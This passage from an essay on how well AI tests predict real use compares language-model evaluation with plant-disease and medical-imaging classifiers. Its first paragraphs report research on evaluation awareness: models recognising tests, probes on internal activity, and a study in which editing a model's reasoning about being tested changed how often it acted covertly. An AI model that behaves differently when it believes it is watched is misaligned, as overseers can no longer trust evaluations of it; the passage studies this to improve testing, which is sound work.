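| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Counting only the spontaneous remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests. Researchers can instead look for unspoken awareness in a model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read this activity could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to formally assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

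It is harder to establish how much awareness changes a model's behaviour. In the November post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

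Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. There is some experimental evidence that awareness of being tested affects behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly.

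Testing a leaf classifier on more farms gives a better estimate of its accuracy on farms, because its output doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. Adding more tests of a language model, however, may not help if the model identifies all of them as tests. Evaluators would need tests that closely resemble real use, or evidence that the model behaves the same way whether or not it identifies its input as a test.

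### Open-ended answers and broad pretraining

A leaf classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and an expert or a laboratory can usually establish which one is right. General-purpose models write open-ended answers, and many requests have no single correct answer. Evaluators also have no equivalent of a molecular test to establish whether a model would misbehave in an untested situation. They can count the cases of misbehaviour they find, but they can't calculate recall without knowing how many they missed. This makes any gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use harder to measure, though not necessarily larger.

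Broad pretraining may narrow some gaps. When trained only on laboratory images, large vision-language models lost less accuracy on field images than smaller networks did. A general-purpose model is also trained on so many styles of writing that a change of wording may affect it less than a change of background affects a leaf classifier. It would therefore be a mistake to expect general-purpose models to show drops like the 68 points Mohanty and colleagues found.

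### Whether statisticians already knew this

A sceptic could reply that the plant studies only add examples of what statisticians have long known. Good results on a random split don't guarantee good results on data from other sources, and the rarer a disease is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. On this view, anyone testing general-purpose AI could start from these rules without the plant studies.

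The sceptic is right about the principle, but knowing it did not reliably change practice. In 2018, Zech and colleagues wrote that no study had yet assessed whether neural networks for radiology worked on data from outside their training hospitals, despite a rapid push to develop such systems. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays were accurate on images from sources seen in training but poor on images from other sources. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems still commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients.

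*Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, reports an AUROC on one collection of 83.13% for a model trained on that collection and 81.25% for a model trained on another, so a large drop is not inevitable. But it also recommends collecting training and test images on identical equipment whenever possible. That is sensible for a model that will only be used with that equipment, but for any other model it would remove from the test one of the differences most likely to reveal a failure.

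The general rule also doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose. Shibuya could not have used it to predict that the cucumber model would lose far more accuracy on other farms than the strawberry model. Only tests on those farms could show this, and Boulent and colleagues found in their review that independent tests were still rare in plant research nine years after Ben-David and colleagues published their bound.
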